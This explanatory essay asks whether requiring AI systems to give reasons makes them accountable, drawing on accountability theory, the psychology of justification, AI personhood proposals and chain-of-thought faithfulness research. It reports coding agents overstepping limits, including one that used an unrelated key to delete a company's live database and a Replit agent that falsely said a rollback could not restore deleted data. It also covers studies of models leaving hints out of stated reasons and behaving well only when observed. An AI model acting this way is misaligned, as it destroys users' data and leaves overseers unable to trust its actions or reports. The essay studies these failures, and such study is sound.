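# Does Requiring AI Systems to Justify Their Actions Make Them Accountable?

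## What is accountability, and what part does justification play in it?

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The term often comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now do work that people used to be accountable for, such as ranking job applicants, assessing borrowers and deciding which claims to pay. Some of these systems are AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking a series of actions with little supervision.

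Governments and other bodies have responded with guidelines that call for transparent, explainable and accountable systems. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, mapped these documents and found that the terms overlap heavily, with different words used for the same idea. A recurring demand in rules and proposals is that a system give reasons for what it does. This demand rests on the assumption that having to justify itself makes a system accountable. Whether it does depends first on what accountability is.

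### A relation with three stages

Much of the writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted to know whether the European Union suffered from an accountability deficit, but found the word too vague to settle the matter. People used it for transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general. He called it "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against". To define it more precisely, he returned to the practice from which the word comes. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents entered the results in the Domesday Books. Rulers now owe the account to the ruled, but one party still has to present it to another.

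Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor, superior or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Accountability usually involves three stages. First, the actor tells the forum about its tasks, its procedures and their outcomes, and after a failure it also explains and justifies what it did. The two then debate, and the forum can dispute whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A press release does not provide this kind of accountability, because the actor chooses what to include and addresses nobody who can challenge it.

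Scholars disagree about whether the last stage belongs in the definition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, even if the forum never uses them, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, and because informal harm also counts. His example of informal harm is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose career collapsed amid publicity about allegations of nepotism. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

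Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three parts to AI and says more bluntly that there is no accountability without sanctions. He also notes a narrower view, which he credits to Lindberg, that accountability includes sanctions only for failing to answer or answering inadequately. On that view, an actor who answered every question in full would face no sanction as part of accountability, however bad the conduct those answers revealed. That seems inadequate for anyone who lost money through the conduct, so the wider view is better here. Kun also observes that work on accountable AI mostly deals with the request for information and the response and often does not mention debate, an omission that matters for rules about reasons.

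Transparency is the usual substitute for accountability. Publishing a system's code or documentation gives a forum material to examine, but Bovens does not count this as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. He also distinguishes accountability from control. A minister can steer an agency with orders, budgets and laws without anyone explaining anything. By the same reasoning, an engineer who can switch off an AI system controls it, but this does not require anyone to account for what the system did.

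### What the relation needs in order to exist

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, start one step earlier, with delegation. Someone hands over a task, power goes with it, and accountability is the counterweight. They name three preconditions:

- **Authority recognition.** The party that delegates grants authority, and the party that receives it accepts that a forum will call it to account. Without this, any report is a favour.
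- **Interrogation.** Someone outside must be able to scrutinise the conduct. A person who answers only to their own conscience may be morally responsible but is not accountable.
- **Limitation of power.** The forum's monitoring must actually constrain what the other party can do with the delegated task.

A party can also be accountable for something without being morally to blame for it. Under strict liability, for example, the law makes a party pay regardless of fault.

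Novelli and colleagues then divide any accountability relation into seven features, which they illustrate with a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. (Their "agent" is the actor in Bovens's terms.)

| Feature | Question | The bank loan |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Granting a loan |
| Range | About what? | The algorithm that evaluates creditworthiness |
| Agent | Who? | The bank using the AI |
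| Forum | To whom? | The customer |
| Standard | According to what? | Whether the data discriminate |
| Process | How? | The customer requests an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | Possibly a revision of the decision |

The explanation fills one of the seven rows, the means by which the customer calls the bank to account. The bank could supply it and still leave the last row empty. Novelli and colleagues are less strict than Kun about such omissions. They identify four goals that accountability can serve (compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement) and argue that a regime lacking one of them is a surrogate for accountability rather than nothing at all. That fairly describes how institutions work, though a surrogate may be little comfort to the customer.

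### Explaining, justifying and excusing

Explaining and justifying are different acts, though Bovens puts "explain and justify" together and people often do both in one sentence. Explaining an action means stating what caused it, while justifying it means giving the reasons that are supposed to make it right or permissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes justification from explanation with the case of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. But the government may have acted because certain ministers hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. If the opposition demanded reasons, the ministers could give the argument about obesity, which might be a sound justification but would be a false explanation of why the government acted. In *Othello*, by contrast,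 Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but nothing justifies the killing.

In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin argues that someone who offers a justification denies that the action was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse denies responsibility for it. In his example of a dropped tea tray, as retold in Prospect's *Everyday philosophy*, "I dropped it to distract everyone, because a row was about to break out" is a justification, and "A wasp stung me" is an excuse. Excuses also have limits. A person can plead inadvertence after stepping on a snail, but hardly after stepping on a baby.

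The distinction applies when organisations give the familiar reply that the computer made a mistake. That may explain what happened, but in an argument about blame it is an excuse that takes responsibility away from the speaker without saying who is responsible instead.

### Attributability, answerability and liability

Other terms concern the party that gives the reasons. Attributability means that an action or outcome properly counts as a particular party's own. If a bus passenger stamps on a stranger's foot, that action is attributable to the passenger, but falling on the foot because the driver braked is not.

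People are answerable for something if others can fittingly ask them for their reasons for it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, illustrates the limit of answerability with the question "Why are you so short?" Someone who asks this can at most be asking for a cause, since it makes no sense to demand that people justify their height. By contrast, if George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary although she dislikes them and has dropped heavy hints, she can fittingly ask him for his reasons.

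A party is liable when the law makes it pay, repair the damage or face punishment. An employer may have to pay for a fence that its delivery driver knocked down, even if the employer was nowhere near it. A party can also be responsible without being liable. Cammiss, Hayes and Doherty (2025), in *Defending the integrity principle*, call responsibility necessary but not sufficient for criminal liability, because a defendant may have a legally recognised defence.

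Philosophers disagree about how sharply these terms divide. Smith's article replies to Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), which argues for three distinct kinds of moral responsibility. Shoemaker calls the third kind accountability, by which he means openness to sanction for flouting the basic demands of a relationship. This is narrower than what Bovens means by the word. According to the review *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the three kinds in Shoemaker's later book concern character, judgement and regard for others. One of his examples is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer. He argues that her love reflects who she is, but that there is no point in asking her to justify it.

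Smith thinks that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, the mother's love does respond to reasons, namely her shared history with the boy; a woman who had given him up at birth would presumably not feel it. Smith concedes that she cannot prove this and that examples will not settle the disagreement. But both philosophers accept that it makes sense to demand justification only for what reflects someone's own assessment of reasons. It is not obvious that AI systems meet this condition. Smith also says that legal punishment may have its own conditions, which is a good reason to keep liability separate from the other two terms.

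### A suspended payment

In a hypothetical case, a city's benefits office buys an AI agent from a software company to review housing payments. The company is the system's developer, the office is its deployer, and the caseworker who gives it files each morning is its user. Six days before a claimant's rent is due, the agent suspends her payment and sends her a letter saying it did so because the income she declared does not match her employer's payroll records.

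At the information stage, the claimant learns from the letter what happened and on what ground. Its one sentence is both an explanation (the mismatch caused the suspension) and a justification (the office's rules allow a suspension when there is a mismatch). But she does not see the payroll record or learn how large a mismatch has to be. Nor can she tell whether the agent acted on something else, such as a flag on her address, and cited payroll because it fits the rules, much as the ministers with shares could talk about obesity. A stated reason is faithful if it reports what produced the action and merely plausible if it only sounds right, but a reader cannot tell which it is from the wording alone.

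The letter lets the claimant begin the debate stage. Suppose the payroll record belongs to another woman with the same name. The claimant can write back and say so, and the agent may reply fluently with more reasons. But a forum has to be able to press the matter until someone checks the record, and the letter doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

Putting the caseworker on the telephone may not help much. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) imagine a public servant who ranks job candidates with rating software after poor training in its limits. She can truthfully say that, given the time she had and what she knew, the software's rating looked like the fairest and most accurate method available. No reasonable person should accept this answer, because she does not understand the software well enough to justify its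 result. Loi and Spielkamp argue that blaming her does not achieve accountability either. They add that the public may have a right to answers from the official who uses the software but not from its developer, which would make answerability only a formality. The benefits caseworker could easily be in the same position, giving an honest answer that does not help the claimant.

The letter contributes nothing to the last stage, since it does not restore the payment, cover the charge for late rent or identify anyone who must. A tribunal might order the office to pay. The company might update the agent, which is the kind of result that Kun regards as the real purpose of accountability. Whether they have the power to do these things does not depend on what the agent wrote. If nobody meets the conditions for blame, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible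 though no one qualifies.

### Why demand reasons at all?

The letter is still useful. If the payment had stopped without explanation, the claimant could not have told whether she had missed a form, broken a rule or been affected by someone else's mistake, and the wrong payroll record would have stayed in the system. Because the letter gives the reason, she can quickly spot the error, since she knows where she works. Williams and colleagues point to a wider benefit. Finding out what went wrong helps people prevent it from happening again, and those who run a system have an incentive to take care if they expect to answer for what it does.

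A reason also gives her something to contest. It commits the office to a ground that a tribunal can examine, and if the office later relies on the address flag instead, that change is itself evidence. Some laws give people information about automated decisions partly to help them challenge those decisions.

The moral argument goes further, because it would hold even if the suspension were correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* sets out the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. On this theory, nobody can justify such an act to others, which is what wrong acts have in common. Scanlon locates the distinctive value of human life in the capacity to assess reasons, and respect for a person means treating her according to principles that she could not reasonably reject. An office that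 cuts off her rent money without explanation gives her no reasons to assess, and so fails to respect her as a person.

Forst (2017), in *The Justification of Basic Rights*, treats justification as the fundamental right. He argues that persons are equal "normative authorities", each entitled to demand and give reasons for the rules that bind them all, and that a legal or political order that cannot be justified to them dominates them. The review *Rainer Forst, The Right to Justification* (2015) infers that a victim of injustice complains less about receiving too small a share than about having a demand for justification ignored. On this view, a claimant whose payments stopped would still have a grievance if she got all the money back but never learned why they had stopped.

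Besch (2020), in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, argues that Forst's test for acceptable reasons relies on an idea of reasonableness that leads to a vicious regress. If Besch is right, the foundation of Forst's theory is in doubt. But the ordinary belief that a public office owes people reasons when it stops their income does not depend on such an ambitious theory.

The greater difficulty is that both theories support much more than a letter. Scanlon's test is whether an act is justifiable, and an office can send a well-written reason for an act that isn't. Forst's right includes taking part as an equal in settling the rules, and receiving a letter is a very small part of that. A reason made up to fit the regulations shows the claimant no respect, even if the agent words it politely. Whether the letter helps to make anyone accountable therefore depends on whether the stated reason is what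 produced the suspension, whether the claimant, a tribunal or an auditor can test it, and who bears the consequences if it is wrong.

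## Can an AI system itself be the party held to account?

The AI agent sent the letter about the suspended rent payment, so it seems natural to hold the agent to account for it. Whether that is possible depends on how accountability affects whoever is held to account, and most of the evidence on that comes from studies of people.

### What accountability does to people

People generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built a theory of judgement on this assumption in 1985, as summarized in Psych Safety's *Accountability*. A caseworker who expects to defend a suspension before a tribunal can guess that the first question will be "Did you check that the payroll record was hers?" and so has a reason to check beforehand.

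Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments on this effect and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It helps under fairly narrow conditions. People examine their own thinking most critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also matters that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and how people reached their judgement, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Lerner and Tetlock suggest treating thought as an internalised dialogue, and under these conditions people imagine answering to someone demanding.

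Someone asked to justify a decision can simply agree with the audience if they know what it thinks, or defend a view they already hold, instead of thinking the question through. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss this danger in intelligence agencies, where analysts may end up telling their political superiors what they want to hear. The demand for reasons may then change only what analysts say they think, not how they think.

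It also matters what people have to answer for. Under process accountability they answer for how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. A rule that requires reasons is mostly a form of process accountability.

Laboratory studies tend to favour process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list experiments in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and stop putting money into failing projects just because they had already spent so much on them. One proposed explanation is that people who must answer for results become too anxious to think flexibly. But Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they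 looked for a method that almost anyone would accept. Office staff usually do know, and can satisfy an evaluator by following the approved procedure even when it is a bad one.

A much longer experiment favoured outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015, and could revise their probabilities until each question closed. One group was accountable for process, meaning its use of a set of forecasting guidelines, such as looking up how often similar events had happened. Another group received the same guidelines but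 was accountable only for accuracy. A third was accountable for both, and a control group for neither.

Accountable forecasters did better than the control group. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over the ten months. But the forecasters who answered for process shared knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Chang and colleagues admit that no such comparison is quite fair, since a critic can always object that the guidelines were too vague or were the wrong ones. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that demanding reasons is the best way to get good decisions, though it may help the people who read the reasons more than the people who give them.

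Sometimes accountability can't help at all. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of analysts who must judge which countries are developing nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look guilty and some guilty ones look innocent, so the analysts will make mistakes however hard anyone presses them. Pressure can only change which mistakes they make. An analyst afraid of missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms.

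Accountability can also do harm. In some of the studies that Tetlock and Mellers cite, people who had to account for themselves became more defensive or let weak evidence distract them. Hall (2015) also lists increased age stereotyping and wasted resources. In the simulated meeting behind *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies, when held accountable, sometimes emphasised what was socially acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

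### Which parts of this an AI system has

Accountability can improve a caseworker's decisions only if she understands that someone will ask for her reasons, can change her conduct in response, and has something to lose if her answer is poor.

Current AI agents understand a demand for justification well enough for practical purposes. An agent can answer the question it is asked about a particular suspension and respond to a follow-up. Philosophers may dispute whether this is understanding in the full sense, but a tribunal can question an agent without settling that dispute.

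It is more doubtful that an AI system adjusts to the demand for justification. If the benefits office tells its agent that every suspension will need a justification, that instruction becomes part of the text the agent works from. The agent may well compare more records before it acts, or it may only write a better letter. Research on people gives no reason to assume it will check more carefully, since people facing the same demand sometimes improve only how they present their decisions, not how they make them.

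The hardest requirement for the agent to meet is having something to lose. The caseworker can lose her job or her colleagues' respect, but the agent has no salary or career, and it carries nothing over from one file to the next unless somebody has set it up to.

Some AI systems with goals could have something at stake, because shutting them down would prevent them from reaching those goals. But an agent that acted to avoid shutdown would have a reason to hide its mistakes as well as a reason not to make them. People with something to lose are not always honest either. Tetlock and Mellers recall that the food company H. J. Heinz once gave division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services they had not yet received.

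### A confession from a coding agent

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials while working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should do no harm. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent then found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The block held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and some rental firms could no longer find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

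When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." It added that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked and had not understood what it was doing. In the longer text that Gizmodo printed, the agent also said it should have asked Crane first or found a non-destructive solution. In Austin's terms, this is neither a justification nor an excuse, because the agent accepts that the action was wrong and does not claim that anything else was responsible.

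The agent's confession is a better answer than many officials give. It also suggests that the agent had the relevant rules, since Crane had put explicit safety rules into the project's configuration and the agent could apply them to its action afterward. But the rules did not stop the agent beforehand, which is when accountability is supposed to affect what people do. The confession may not even reflect why the agent acted as it did. Live Science cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic.

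The people in the story did have something at stake. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane's business was in chaos for 30 hours and that he contacted lawyers. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, could have lost customers, and his team restored the data within half an hour of contacting Crane. The agent lost nothing, and its makers may not have lost much either, since Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

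Railway's explanation was more useful than the agent's. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted storage through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. The agent's key also gave access to everything in the account, because the process for creating keys did not make it obvious which level of access to choose. Railway then added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Railway has its own interests to protect, and Cooper described the culprit as a "rogue customer AI". But Railway could find and correct the fault in its own product, and an agent's list of its own failings is little help with that.

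An agent's account can also make matters worse. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier incident, in July 2025, when a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data with a rollback. He recovered the data anyway, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent, when prompted, scored its own conduct 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. This severe judgement had no consequences for the agent. It was Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who responded in public, and his company separated development databases from live ones.

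Apologies from AI agents have become familiar. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. One agent's apology has no effect on the next agent unless a developer changes something.

### Is retraining a punishment?

Developers often respond to a serious failure by retraining the system, restricting what it can do or shutting it down. These measures can look like sanctions because they resemble what happens to people who fail at work, such as being sent on a course, losing a licence or being dismissed.

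A mechanic who replaces worn brakes is not punishing the car. A sanction works partly because people expect it and change their behavior in advance to avoid it, while a repair works without any such expectation. This gives a rough test for AI systems. A consequence can function as a sanction if the system would have acted differently because it expected that consequence. Otherwise it is a repair, even if it changes the system drastically.

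Retraining a model usually amounts to repairing it. Developers score the model's outputs and adjust it so that low-scoring ones become rarer. This can change its conduct more thoroughly than a fine changes a person's. Although the process resembles reward and punishment, the adjustment works whether or not the model dreads a low score. A model might learn to recognise when someone is scoring it and behave accordingly. Its conduct would then depend partly on what it expects, but the result could be a system that behaves well only under observation.

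A restriction can protect future customers without targeting the agent or penalising anyone. Railway's new delay, for example, applies to everyone who deletes storage through its interface, including human programmers and ordinary automated scripts.

A court or company that ordered a shutdown, the penalty that sounds most severe, would have trouble saying what it was shutting down. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was one running copy of a product, built on a model that other customers also used. Stopping that copy would do it no identifiable harm, while withdrawing the whole model would hurt its developer and customers.

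Kun gives the example of a Houston school district that used a company's secret algorithm to score its teachers, and used the scores to decide whom to dismiss and whom to pay more. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm produced a score. About ten years after adopting the algorithm, the district stopped using it because the teachers won in court. Ending its use protected the teachers but did not punish the algorithm.

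Kun regards reward and punishment only as tools for improving future conduct, and retraining might seem to achieve that without either. If the benefits agent stops confusing women who share a name, claimants are better off whether or not anything has suffered for the mistake.

But somebody has to decide to retrain the system. Kun insists on sanctions because they can compel an actor to answer questions, accept a judgement and change. Sanctions can't compel an AI system that has nothing to lose, so a tribunal needs to be able to sanction the person or company that can order the retraining.

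### Agents designed to give accounts

Kun complained in 2025 that people too often could not question AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. The complaint about sanctions still holds, but the other two apply less well to agents that now answer at length, although a fluent discussion may still not get anyone to check a payroll record. Kun proposes that the forum put its questions about the AI to a responsible party, such as the company that develops or operates it.

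Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software agents themselves to give accounts and to demand them from others. Such an agent would plan for questions about its work, for instance by choosing a method that keeps a log. After acting, it would give its reasons, debate them and carry out any remedy the forum required.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional fleet of robots after an earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the wounded get much worse. The human operator asks why it did not take a more direct route, and the robot replies that a rescue robot was in the way and that it then met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot cites a rule that allows one only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. So the operator lowers the limit to one hour for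 every robot and sends a delivery drone with the supplies.

This exchange includes the debate that Kun observed is often missing from work on accountable AI. The robot's answers help the operator find a bad rule that a one-sentence letter might never have revealed. Cranefield and Oren borrow a list of four kinds of remedy: correcting the failure, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation and preventing a repetition. Their operator only corrects the failure and tries to prevent a repetition, and no robot is sanctioned. Later, several mapping drones break down because the operator has postponed their maintenance to get more flights out of them. The supervisor traces the fault to the operator, who should have consulted a technician.

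Cranefield and Oren think that sanctions could work on software. They argue that a rational agent would put more resources into the tasks it was accountable for, to avoid a penalty. They also expect that it wouldn't show some of the side effects accountability has on people, such as excessive caution.

This is plausible for an agent with a built-in measure of success that goes down whenever a forum penalises it. But the designer decides how far it goes down, if at all, so the forum would be relying on the designer for its penalties to have any effect. It is also unclear how well the argument fits agents built on language models, which usually have no such explicit measure while they work. The proposal is a promising way to make agents better at accounting for their own conduct, but it gives much less reason to think that they could bear the consequences.

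### Legal personhood, ships and corporations

The party held to account need not be human. A corporation, for example, has no feelings but can own property, make contracts and pay fines. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argued that AI systems resemble corporations because both are non-human agents that pursue goals. He suggested that, under certain conditions, AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents and have a limited form of legal personhood. He did not think that existing systems qualified. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they could function as moral agents or if some arrangement transferred the liability to another party.

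In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign to solve practical problems, rather than asking what an AI system really is. They propose assigning these rights and responsibilities separately. Societies could then sanction an AI system without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

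Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as a precedent for sanctioning AI agents. A court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for harm it has caused. Courts acquired this power because shipowners are often far away or hidden behind multiple companies, so suing them may be futile. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it causes harm, the victims have no one to sue. If the agent had limited legal personhood, they could sue it directly, and a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, so that others could find it, just as they can find a company through its registered address.

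A scheme like this could compensate victims, which a confession cannot do, but it is less clear that it would influence the agent's conduct. A fine influences a corporation because directors, employees and shareholders stand to lose by it, and some of them can change what the corporation does. Arresting a ship influences an owner who wants it back. The ownerless agent has nobody like this inside or behind it. Unless someone has designed it to protect its bank balance, taking its money is more like settling a debt than imposing a punishment.

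If the agent does have an owner, personhood could protect the owner. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose the company that built the benefits agent registers it as a legal person and gives it £500. The claimant wins her case, the tribunal takes the £500, and the company registers an identical agent the next morning. The comparison with ships doesn't help here, because a ship is expensive and its owner cannot copy it, whereas seizing one copy of a program puts little pressure on a company that has others.

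Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer, because they recommend this kind of personhood especially for systems with no owner or no identifiable owner. If a system has no owner, treating it as a person shields no one. Owners who cannot be found are a harder case, since the rule might encourage other owners to make themselves hard to trace. Legislators could require each registered agent to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it might do, and could also keep its makers liable. That would make personhood less of a shield, but it would do so by putting the burden back on people and companies. The benefits agent has a known developer and deployer, so the claimant gains nothing if the law treats the agent as a person.

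## Do an AI system's stated reasons say why it acted?

A tribunal can hold the software company or the benefits office to account for the suspended rent payment, and the agent's letter may help by showing the tribunal what went wrong and the company what to repair. But if the agent acted on a flag against the claimant's address and its letter cites payroll records, the tribunal and the company would both investigate the wrong cause.

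### Where a stated reason comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly computing what text is likely to follow the text so far. When someone asks why it gave an answer, it generates a reason in the same way, working from the question, its answer and the request for a reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so it cannot report on that process. But training has made it good at writing coherent, helpful text, so it will usually give a reason that fits the answer, whether or not that reason played any part in producing it.

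An AI system can misdescribe how it reached an answer even when the task is a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup table.

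Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems a better guide to why a model answered as it did than a reason given afterwards, because the model can use what it has already written. But a model can also start from an answer and write steps that lead to it. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a prompt set a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. The model's derivation reached 4 by way of 0.8, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards, producing 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

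Barez and colleagues think the design of language models makes such gaps likely. A model runs many computations at once, and several may lead to the same answer, but an explanation is a single sequence of sentences. The explanation will therefore usually leave something out, even if nothing in the model's training encourages concealment. They admit that much of the evidence for this comes from small models.

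People also invent reasons. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers handed people a picture of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest justified a choice they had never made. Barez and colleagues still defend expecting more of a machine. They argue that people in important positions face cross-examination against documents, that nobody normally trains people to separate what they say from what they think, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal workings in ways that would be wrong with a person. Their point about documents is the most useful here, since a tribunal can also check an agent's letter against the file, provided someone does the checking.

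### Planting an influence

Researchers usually cannot read a model's reasons directly from its internal workings, so they test its stated reasons by introducing a possible influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

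Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when it led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

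In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models that write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from a user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are not reliable signs of candour.

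Both models date from early 2025, and later tests cover many more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Acknowledgement was most common for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%) and least common when the prompt said that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%).

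However, the affected person seldom receives the chain of thought. Young also searched the reasoning texts and the final answers for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. The answers may instead omit it because they are much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of what it contains. In either case, someone who reads only the answer learns less than someone who also reads the reasoning. A word search also cannot show whether a model relied on the professor or only mentioned one.

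In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) sorted 10,506 cases by where the model mentioned the hint. Only the reasoning text mentioned it in 55.4% of cases, only the final answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. The benefits claimant, who has only the letter, is like someone who sees only the final answer. A tribunal should therefore ask for the agent's reasoning text as well, though some developers release only a summary of it, and even the full text may omit what mattered.

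### Disputes about the tests

DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% of the time in Young's. Young offers three explanations: the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and the newer judge may have accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. Young rescored the same responses with a keyword search, leaving unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for hints that cited a professor rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A keyword search can easily detect that a text mentions a professor, but deciding whether its argument relies on the professor's opinion is much harder. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how reliably a model discloses what influenced it, and a company that presented one to a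 tribunal should have to explain how it got the figure. Still, on both published figures, DeepSeek R1 left out an influence on its answer at least a quarter of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a chain of thought has to compress a complicated computation, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the failed chains, such as replacing the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, or making the model "unlearn" individual steps. For some models, more than half of the failed chains passed one of these tests.

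Zaman and Srivastava also had models try more than once. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. Extra tries made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or took the form of black squares beside the suggested option. They infer that some omissions occur because a written explanation compresses the model's reasoning, and that others have a deeper cause.

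They are right that leaving something out of an account does not mean the rest is made up. But a forum normally gets one account, not the most complete of 16, and an account can describe a real step while omitting the fact that matters most. Suppose the address flag led the agent to search the claimant's file for a problem, and the search turned up the payroll mismatch. The mismatch would then be part of the agent's reasoning, but the letter would still leave out the flag, which might be her best ground for complaint.

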